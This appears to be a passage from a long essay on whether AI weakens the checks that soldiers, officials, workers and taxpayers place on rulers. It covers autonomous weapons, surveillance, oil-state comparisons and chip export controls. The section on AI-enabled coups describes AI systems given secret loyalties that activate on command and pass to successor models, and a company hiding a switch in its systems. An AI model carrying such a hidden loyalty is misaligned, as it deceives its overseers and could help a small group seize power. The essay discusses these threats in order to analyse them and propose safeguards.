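Weapons that pick their own targets are older than modern AI. Since about 1980, warships have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Missiles and radars are easy for a machine to recognise. Telling a rebel from a bystander is much harder, and no government is publicly known to have put down a protest with weapons that chose their own targets.

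Armies do not publish how often their weapons operate without a human decision, so outsiders cannot say exactly how common this is in 2026. Official plans are an unreliable guide. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) mentions Replicator, an American programme meant to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

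No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, although the laws of war apply to them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The resolution is not binding. The older negotiations in Geneva work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement there.

These rules are mainly meant to ensure that weapons hit the right targets in war. They do little to preserve soldiers' ability to check their own government by refusing orders. If one officer exercises careful judgement and then launches 1,000 drones, a human has made the decision, but the ruler has needed the consent of only one person where he might once have needed 1,000. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* similarly argues that it matters whom a ruler needs in order to use force, as well as whom the weapon hits.

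### Police and offices

Police work involves watching people and arresting them, and AI affects the two differently. Watching used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 employees and about twice as many informants for a population of 16 million. Far fewer people can now do this work with software that searches faces, messages and payments. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 Carnegie index in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance.

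The Stasi's files did not save the East German regime. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Police officers still have to make the arrests, and they can hold back just as soldiers can. But surveillance may let a ruler avoid testing whether they would. The crises that Croissant and colleagues studied began only after the police had failed to contain a crowd. If software identifies the organisers early, a few dozen willing officers can arrest them at home, before a crowd forms that soldiers or police might refuse to shoot at.

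In civil administration, software already makes decisions that officials used to make one at a time. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to bill people for welfare payments they had supposedly not been entitled to. It spread their annual income evenly over the year, which overstated what many had earned while on benefits. The method was unlawful, and the scheme raised debts against more than 400,000 people before the government ended it.

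Human officials did not prevent this. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. Still, a caseworker who checks each file can notice that a debt makes no sense and decline to send the letter. Once the computer sent the letters, far fewer people could stop one.

Many official acts need only one signature, and for these, copies of one AI system could be a better safeguard than separate human officials. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. If each of 20 officials is 10% likely to sign something improper, and each decides independently, a president who asks them all has an 88% chance of finding one who will. That chance falls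 to 10% if all 20 posts use copies of a system that is 10% likely to sign, because the copies would all make the same decision.

### How a small group might take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes how these changes could make coups easier. Its premise is that anyone who wants to seize a state today needs many people to cooperate, and that AI able to do those people's work would end this need. A head of government, a general or the head of an AI company could attempt such a coup.

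"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it works normally for the state until the person it is loyal to gives the order. AI systems increasingly help develop their successors, so they might pass such a loyalty on. A few people could also have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before others catch up.

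They propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties and protect it against tampering. They also want governments to require official systems to obey the law rather than any individual, to get military AI from more than one supplier, and to ensure that no small group has sole access to the best systems. In a later podcast interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also recommended that several branches of government have access to the best AI.

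Using several suppliers is a form of De Bruin's second force, and her results suggest that it will not work by itself. Human guards resist a coup because they expect to lose from it. Drones have no such expectation, so they will resist only if their makers trained them to or their commanders order them to. Several AI forces under one loyal minister would provide no protection against that minister.

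Hadshar told Qureshi that she mainly imagines extreme concentration of power coming about through a few organisations using AI to turn the public against their opponents and to strike deals with people who might otherwise block them. She does not think robot armies are the most likely route. Her main scenario would fit Weber's broad definition of power better than it fits the view that force is decisive.

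*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an online essay, repeats a common account in which armoured horsemen favoured rule by the few until gunpowder made large numbers of ordinary men valuable in war. Engels also thought that gunpowder had brought down the nobility. According to the essay, mass-produced smart weapons may reverse this shift, because robot soldiers may follow orders that people would refuse and because it may become cheap to find and kill dissenters. Governments could then ignore mass protests.

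The historical evidence that mass armies lead to democracy is weak. One reader objected that gunpowder and massed infantry had clearly overtaken the mounted knight by about 1500, but democracy had not followed. Mass armies also fought for Hitler and Stalin. At most, the history shows that rulers who need many soldiers have some reason to bargain with them, though rulers have often found ways to raise armies with fewer concessions.

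Another reader argued that the hard part is holding a country afterwards. Unless people accept an occupier's rule, the reader said, insurgents can keep it from using the mines and factories it came for, and robots are no better than riflemen at winning that acceptance. The reader conceded that this argument fails if the ruler is willing to kill or drive out the whole population. It also assumes the ruler wants something the population can withhold.

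### What might still restrain a ruler

Machines need fuel, spare parts and repairs. In the early 2010s the US Air Force used well over 100 people to keep one patrol of armed drones in the air around the clock. The mechanics, programmers and lorry drivers behind an automated army could refuse to work, just as soldiers can refuse to shoot.

This is a real check, but probably a weaker one. A mechanic does not have to look at the people in the square, and may not know what the drone he is repairing will do. His refusal also takes longer to have an effect, so an army with a month's supply of spare parts can win a confrontation that lasts a week. There would also be fewer people to persuade or replace, and fewer still if AI learns to do the repairs.

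AI developers could gain the power that soldiers lose. A developer that can switch its systems off, or train them to refuse certain orders, has a veto over how the army uses them. Anthropic openly tried to set such limits when it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that a well-meaning company might also hide a switch in its systems in case a government tried to seize power with them. An audit for secret loyalties would find the switch, removing a check on the government as well as a threat to it.

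Relying on the company's hidden switch would be unwise, because the public cannot tell whether the company would use it only against a dictator or to become one itself. A published rule about which orders the system will refuse is safer, because parliament can debate it and rivals can test it. But the government can also read the rule and buy from another supplier.

The most hopeful possibility is that AI trained to respect the law would refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do. It would not fear a court martial, and it could not be bribed with a promotion. In the example of the 20 commanders, a system that refused such orders 99% of the time would leave the ruler a 1% chance of being obeyed, compared with the 12% he had with independent human commanders. This assumes that the system behaves as its developers intended, which nobody can yet guarantee.

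Coups also tend to have a legal justification. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, which the constitution allows a president to do in some emergencies, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow and reluctant. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members of the assembly voted to end martial law, and the constitutional court later removed Yoon from office. An AI system in the soldiers' place would have had to decide at once whether the order was lawful. If it had wrongly decided that it was, it might have cleared the building before the vote.

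Even if an AI system always judged correctly, the question of who controls it would remain. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that a model's good character is no substitute for the democratic process, and that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence. A general who respects the law usually continues to do so under a new government, but engineers can replace a law-abiding model overnight with one that isn't, unless they need the consent of someone outside the government and are prepared to wait for it.

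## Whether rulers and owners still need ordinary people

People outside a government usually have influence over what it does because it needs something from them. Marxists and Weberians can both accept this, though a Marxist will think first of people's work and a Weberian of their taxes and military service. Both should therefore expect most people's influence to shrink if AI systems do the work and the fighting, and the companies that own those systems pay the taxes.

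Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse what others need from them and bear the consequences. American cotton planters needed their slaves far more than most employers need their staff, but the slaves had no political rights.

### Strikes and taxes

Suppose a factory earns its owner $1 million a day, and strikers want a pay rise that would cost him $20 million in total. Giving in saves him money if he expects the strike to last more than 20 days. If AI can keep the factory earning 90% as much as usual, the strike costs him only $100,000 a day, and it would have to last more than 200 days before giving in saved him money.

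Workers have sometimes used this leverage to win the vote. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, the workers' party called a general strike, and parliament gave in within a week. The number of voters rose about tenfold, although wealthier and better-educated men got extra votes. A second general strike, in 1902, failed to abolish the extra votes. Kim (2007) linked strikes to suffrage reform in 12 Western European countries, but Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, point out that the link does not hold up after controlling for unobserved differences between countries or periods.

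Taxpayers have leverage because collecting taxes by force is expensive. Rulers do better when people report what they earn and mostly pay without resistance, and Tilly's war-making kings often had to offer something in return for that cooperation. Charles I governed England without a parliament for eleven years but had to call one in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war with the Scots. That parliament mainly represented people with taxable property. Most American workers had the vote long before they owed any income tax, which about 4 million people paid in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. The need for taxes therefore explains parliaments better than it explains votes for the poor.

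Governments' reliance on taxes from work may help explain why they look after people who can already vote. The US federal government took in about $4.9 trillion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes, which fall on earnings from work, brought in $1.7 trillion, or 35%. Individual income tax brought in $2.4 trillion, but some of that came from dividends, capital gains and other income from property. Taxes on work therefore supplied between 35% and 84% of the total, and probably more than half, since wages make up most of the income that people declare. Corporate income tax supplied 11%.

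### Why elites shared the vote

When the poor can vote, they may vote to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich still let them vote because they feared revolution and had no other way to make their promises of redistribution believable.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, they could overthrow the elite and take its property. The elite can then promise to share its income, but the poor know it will stop paying once the danger has passed, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can set taxes themselves, even in years when they are too disorganised to revolt.

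Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income when the elite shares nothing, *g* the most that sharing could add, and *r* the yearly income a poor person would have after a revolution, which destroys some of the property. Let *q* be the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. When a chance to revolt comes, the elite has to extend the vote if

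*y* + *g* − β(1 − *q*)*g* < *r*.

The left side is the yearly value of the elite's promise, which equals the income the poor would have in a democracy, *y* + *g*, minus what they expect to lose in years when the elite is safe and stops paying. The inequality holds whenever *q* is below a critical value, *q**. If *y* is 10, *g* is 6, *r* is 13 and β is 0.9, then *q** is about 0.44. When revolt is possible in one year out of five, the promise is worth about 11.7 a year, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. The value rises to about 13.8 when revolt is possible in three years out of five, and the poor will accept the promise.

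A better-organised working class may get welfare payments instead of the vote, because it can make rulers keep their promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why the welfare state began in Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time. Germany fits this explanation imperfectly, because its men could already vote for the national parliament, though the parliament did not choose the government.

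Economists call the elite's difficulty a commitment problem. It was central to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2024) explanation for awarding the economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson.

Aidt and Jensen tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938. The fear of revolution is hard to measure, so they used revolutionary events in other countries, which should alarm a government whatever is happening at home. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 risings in France and parts of Germany. On average, one more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries and a 75% increase in the odds of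 a suffrage reform. Countries ready for reform may also have been more exposed to unrest abroad, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as everything they controlled for to explain the whole result.

In the model, the poor win concessions because they could take the elite's property by force. Strikes play no part, so the model is closer to Weber than to Marx. It also suggests that automation alone would not make people powerless, because a factory that runs without workers is even more valuable to rebels who seize it.

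Automated police and soldiers would be more damaging. If revolt is never possible, the elite in the model gives up nothing. Even if revolt remains possible, the elite may prefer to suppress it. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, the elite extends the vote only if crushing a revolt would cost it more than democracy would. If democracy costs each member of the elite 3 a year and β is again 0.9, the total cost to each is 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. The elite would then share the vote if repression cost each member 40, but would repress the poor if AI reduced that cost to 5.

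Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in their model that the elite cannot take the vote back. They argue that excluding people is difficult once they have voting rights and parties. But it is difficult mostly because those people would resist, and if resistance were hopeless, the elite could withdraw the vote just as it could break its other promises.

### Mass armies

Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, which they attribute to the wider franchise. Much of the increase came with the First World War, so it may be due as much to the need for soldiers as to the wider franchise. In February 1918, during the war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men for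 Vietnam who were too young to vote.

The evidence on taxes is stronger. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and found that countries that raised mass armies increased their top rates far more than countries that did not. Universal suffrage by itself made little difference. Scheve and Stasavage think voters accepted the argument that a state that conscripted the poor to fight should also tax the rich more heavily.

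The link between armies and the vote is weaker. Britain passed its reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 when it had a fairly small volunteer army, and Denmark and the Netherlands widened the vote during the First World War without fighting in it. Aidt and Jensen find only "some evidence" that war led to suffrage reform. Smaller armies therefore need not end democracy, but they remove one of its supports.

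### Two arguments about AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a country that runs on AGI to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and not on taxing its people's work. Their argument runs as follows:

- Governments and companies look after people partly because people bring in taxes and profits, and partly because they can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt.
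- AGI takes enormous amounts of capital to build, so few will control it, and like an oil field it brings in money without much help from the population.
- Governments will come to live on taxing AI companies and their customers. Schools, roads and welfare will no longer pay for themselves, so governments will spend less on them.
- People who no longer earn anything cannot bargain for the money, and a country that taxes its AI companies to support them may fall behind countries that do not.

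Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. They reply to the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that parents without incomes cannot pay those teachers and that the government will have no reason to.

They also borrow a precedent from MacInnes and colleagues (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became more equal. As with gunpowder, there are exceptions, such as the Assyrian kings, who conquered their empire with iron weapons and shared little power.

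*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that economies and states serve people fairly well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought to function. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so people have been on both sides of most transactions.

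Competition then removes people step by step, and each step may look reasonable to the people who take it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses to one that lets AI decide, and a country with slower officials or weaker weapons falls behind its rivals. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement easier. Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Laws become too complicated to follow without AI, and officials come to rely on its advice.

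Drago and Laine mainly fear that a few people will have no reason to care about the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think even those few could lose control, as owners and ministers hand over to AI systems decisions they can no longer follow. Neither owners nor commanders would then really rule. This claim is harder to establish than Drago and Laine's, since a minister who signs whatever an AI adviser proposes may still be able to dismiss the adviser. The claim depends on competition being so fierce that ministers never dare to do so.

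Drago and Laine doubt that governments will pay for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if governments do, because a state that supports everyone from AI profits no longer depends on its citizens, while they depend on it for food and rent. Redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state, which would have to stay responsive to people it did not need.

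### How good is the comparison with oil?

Researchers can test one part of this argument, the comparison with oil states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He considered several explanations, including that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for police and soldiers.

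Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because a badly governed country may have little industry besides oil and be a dictatorship for the same reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by collecting data back to 1800 and following each country over time. They used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between countries. With this method, oil no longer seemed to harm democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as their resource wealth grew, while 19 became more democratic.

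Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had compared oil countries only with their own past. Most of the world became more democratic after the 1970s, so the question is whether oil countries did so more slowly than others. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at about the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year as oil countries.

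Andersen and Ross think oil began to hinder democracy when governments took over their oil industries. Until then, a few Western companies had kept much of the money. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Lall, who filled in gaps in the data with statistical estimates, also found that oil hindered democracy after the nationalisations, though not every reanalysis has confirmed it. The effect is also fairly modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on which year Andersen and Ross took as the turning point.

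If they are right, oil harmed democracy when the money went to the state. AI profits go mainly to private companies, so the comparison with oil will be closer if governments take over those companies or come to depend on taxing them. Drago and Laine suggest checking government accounts for signs of this. By their figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

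In Latin America, oil seems to have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that the rich resist democracy less when the state can pay for schools and pensions with oil money rather than their incomes. AI might have the same effect if the state owned it, but if the rich owned it, a democracy that wanted the money would have to take it from them.

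### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle has kept most of the oil money, and most people remain very poor.

Norway found oil in 1969, when it had been a stable democracy for over sixty years, with honest officials and a press that scrutinised them. Equatorial Guinea found most of its oil in the 1990s, under a president who had taken power in a coup in 1979. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross likewise note that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. This evidence suggests that the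 effect of oil money depends heavily on how a country is governed when the money arrives, which is encouraging for people who live in democracies now.

But Norway has never been in the position Drago and Laine describe. It still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its companies, ministries and army. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall in a country that needs its people, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so in a country that doesn't.

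Oman comes closer to testing that case. Between 1995 and 2014 it had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly over $8,000 a year, and both countries were autocracies. Yet deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, compared with a fall from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose figures Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, rebels controlled much of the province of Dhofar, and he responded by providing schools and clinics as well as sending soldiers.

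Omanis therefore had some political weight even though the state could live without their taxes. This fits the Weberian account better than the Marxist one, and implies that control of force would be decisive if AI took over most work. Drago and Laine doubt that people could still threaten revolt in the face of AI surveillance and armed drones. They add that a ruler who made concessions out of fear could withdraw them later, which is Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem.

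### Voters, customers and scarce workers

The most important objection to both arguments is that people in democracies already have the vote. They could use it to tax AI companies, or to buy shares in them through a public fund, while the state still needs their work. Pensioners are an encouraging example, since few employers need them, yet governments spend more on them than on almost anyone else because they vote. However, pensioners have allies in the workers who expect to retire one day, and who are still needed.

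Legal rights can also fail to protect people. *A Theory of Political Transitions* points out that the rich have a lasting reason to oppose democracy, since the poor use it to tax them. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896. By 1904, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests, it had about 1,300, although the federal constitution still forbade denying the vote because of race. Planters needed black workers as much as before. Neither the law nor their economic importance protected these voters from a state government that controlled the police and the registration offices.

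Voters may also act too late, because they would have the most leverage when rising wages gave them the least reason to use it. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. If making a product takes ten tasks and AI does nine of them cheaply, workers can all move to the tenth and produce far more, so they may earn more than ever. Once AI can do the tenth, their wages fall to what the AI costs.

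The common reply that owners will always need customers is true of a shoe company but not of owners as a class, who would, as Nieswandt noted, only get back money they had given the public. If their machines made 100 units of goods and the public bought 40, the owners would keep 60 instead of 100. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have lived well by selling oil to foreign customers rather than to their own subjects. The reply is partly right about the transition, when supermarkets, landlords and mortgage lenders would lose heavily if the public ran out of money, and so would have good reason to lobby for a basic income. Their influence would last only as long as they remained a large part of the economy.

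Some tasks may also still need human workers, because robots are slow to improve or people prefer a human. The few workers who do these tasks could be very powerful. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. Their contract, signed the following year, also limits the use of automated machinery. Dockers have this power because so much trade has to pass through a few ports. But a strike by nurses or carers, whose work may prove harder to automate, would harm patients first and affect owners mainly when they needed care themselves.

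## Who can command computing power

Advanced AI depends on even fewer places than the trade that gives dockers their power. A handful of companies make the chips and own most of the large data centres, and every site is on some state's territory. Compute is therefore a useful test of the two accounts. If the Marxist account is right, the owners will decide who gets it, or at least shape the rules governments make about it. If the Weberian account is right, governments will be able to direct it even when the owners object.

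### Why compute is easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws as much power as a town. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
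- It is excludable. Two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can shut others out by unplugging it. Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, but they cannot do the same with engineers' talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with one or two companies dominating several of the steps.

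Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control. The first is to see who can build powerful AI, for example by keeping a register of chips or requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report their largest customers. The second is to allocate computing power, as governments do when they pay for researchers' access to it. The third is to enforce rules. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator must renew, and slow down or stop when the licence runs out. A more speculative idea is a chip that begins a large training run only after several parties have approved it, as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

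None of this settles who will govern. Sastry and colleagues count decision-makers at AI companies as "policymakers" too, and they point out that whoever possesses the chips can exclude others from using them. Normally the company possesses them, but the police would if they occupied the building.

Some researchers warn that central control of compute could entrench the powerful and help governments suppress dissent, and that corporations may try to use the state's new powers for their own ends. A mechanism for cutting off a reckless developer's compute would work equally well against a president's critics. They therefore want the controls to cover only industrial-scale computing and to include legal safeguards.

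The control over AI that comes from controlling compute may also weaken. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and running a finished model takes far less than training one. Control of compute therefore gives more power over who can build the next leading model than over who can run a copy of an old one.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that the American company Nvidia designs. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out access to them.

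| Link | Main owner | State with jurisdiction | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only maker of EUV machines |
| Chip making | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of contract production of advanced chips (2020); about 70% of all contract production (2025) |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 90% of data-centre graphics chips (2023) |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, and the country where each site stands | 29%, 20% and 13% of cloud spending (late 2025) |

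The older figures come from Sastry and colleagues. The three companies still lead their markets, though Nvidia's share is the least secure because Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips.

Each of the first three companies could do enormous damage by refusing to supply, yet none is publicly known to have threatened a government with refusal. Mostly, governments have put pressure on the companies. Since 2019 the Dutch government, at Washington's urging, has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In 2020 the United States barred chip makers anywhere from using American technology to supply the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC complied because it could not run its factories without American equipment. It did so even though it made hardly any chips in the United States and had earned about 14% of its revenue from Huawei the year before.

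Armed force would probably work less well on TSMC. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invaded factory would lose the foreign materials, software and engineers it needs every day. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was probably right about the first months after an invasion. An invader could still keep everyone else from getting TSMC's chips.

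These forms of control also give the other side a reason to end its dependence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

### Washington and Nvidia

The United States has used its control of computing power more than any other country has. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits.

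In April 2025 the government required a licence for one of these chips as well, the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July, after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Donald Trump, the government promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. That month the government also took a stake of nearly 10% in the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already awarded.

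In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), this followed months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that keeping American companies out would only help their Chinese competitors. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The testing requirement let the government collect a 25% tariff. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but customs can tax a chip from Taiwan when it enters the country for testing.

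Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve chip sales faster, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If that is true, at least one part of the state was working hard for an owner, Nvidia.

The policy changed direction on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access because Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers and posts to social media users.

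The threshold shows what Sastry and colleagues mean by quantifiable. The rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 16,000. The threshold is 12 million, or about 750 such chips, which is few compared with the more than 100,000 that the largest AI developers train on.

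The rule also covers chips that are already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission to start using its chips for such customers, whoever owns the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. A Malaysian company that owns its building and chips, and has the Malaysian government's approval, therefore still needs a permit from Washington to serve these customers. Because Washington cannot send police to Malaysia, it relies on its power to block the company from getting more chips.

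The Commerce Department normally writes such rules itself, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it disclosed that this one came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A plausible explanation is that the White House thought the bureau too close to the industry. Mann and Skocpol both treat the state as a set of organisations, so it would not be surprising if parts of a government disagreed.

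The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States has therefore tightened its control of the hardware while giving up its only export control on the models themselves.

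### Where is the chip?

Hardware controls work only as well as the government can track the hardware. The November rule relies on paperwork, requiring suppliers to check who owns a data centre's customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would instead require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

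A chip that sends information to the US government is less attractive to buyers in other countries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip contained tracking or a "back door", and Nvidia denied that it did.

### Beijing's side of the gate

Huang won Washington's permission to sell the H200 in China, but he also needed Beijing's. China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it became the stricter of the two governments. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of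 which had to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border, while several of China's biggest internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The seller wanted to sell and those companies needed more computing power, but the deliveries required approval from two governments, and one refusal was enough to block them.

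Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in the previous quarter.

China also has leverage over the chip supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chip-making equipment needs. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of them. It suspended the plan a month later as part of a truce with Washington. After the rule of November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

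### Markets and power lines

States without a chip industry can still control access to their markets. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, and require a company to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Compute also matters under the law, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But the Commission cannot switch off a model in an American data centre. Its power depends on companies wanting to sell to 450 million Europeans, so it more closely resembles the power of Weber's big bank to set terms than an officer's power to give orders.

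Data centres also need electricity. A 2025 Texas law requires data centres and other new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Some companies are building gas plants on site to depend less on the grid. But they still need permits and a pipeline, so they are exchanging one dependence on the state for another, though perhaps a looser one.

### Data centres as targets

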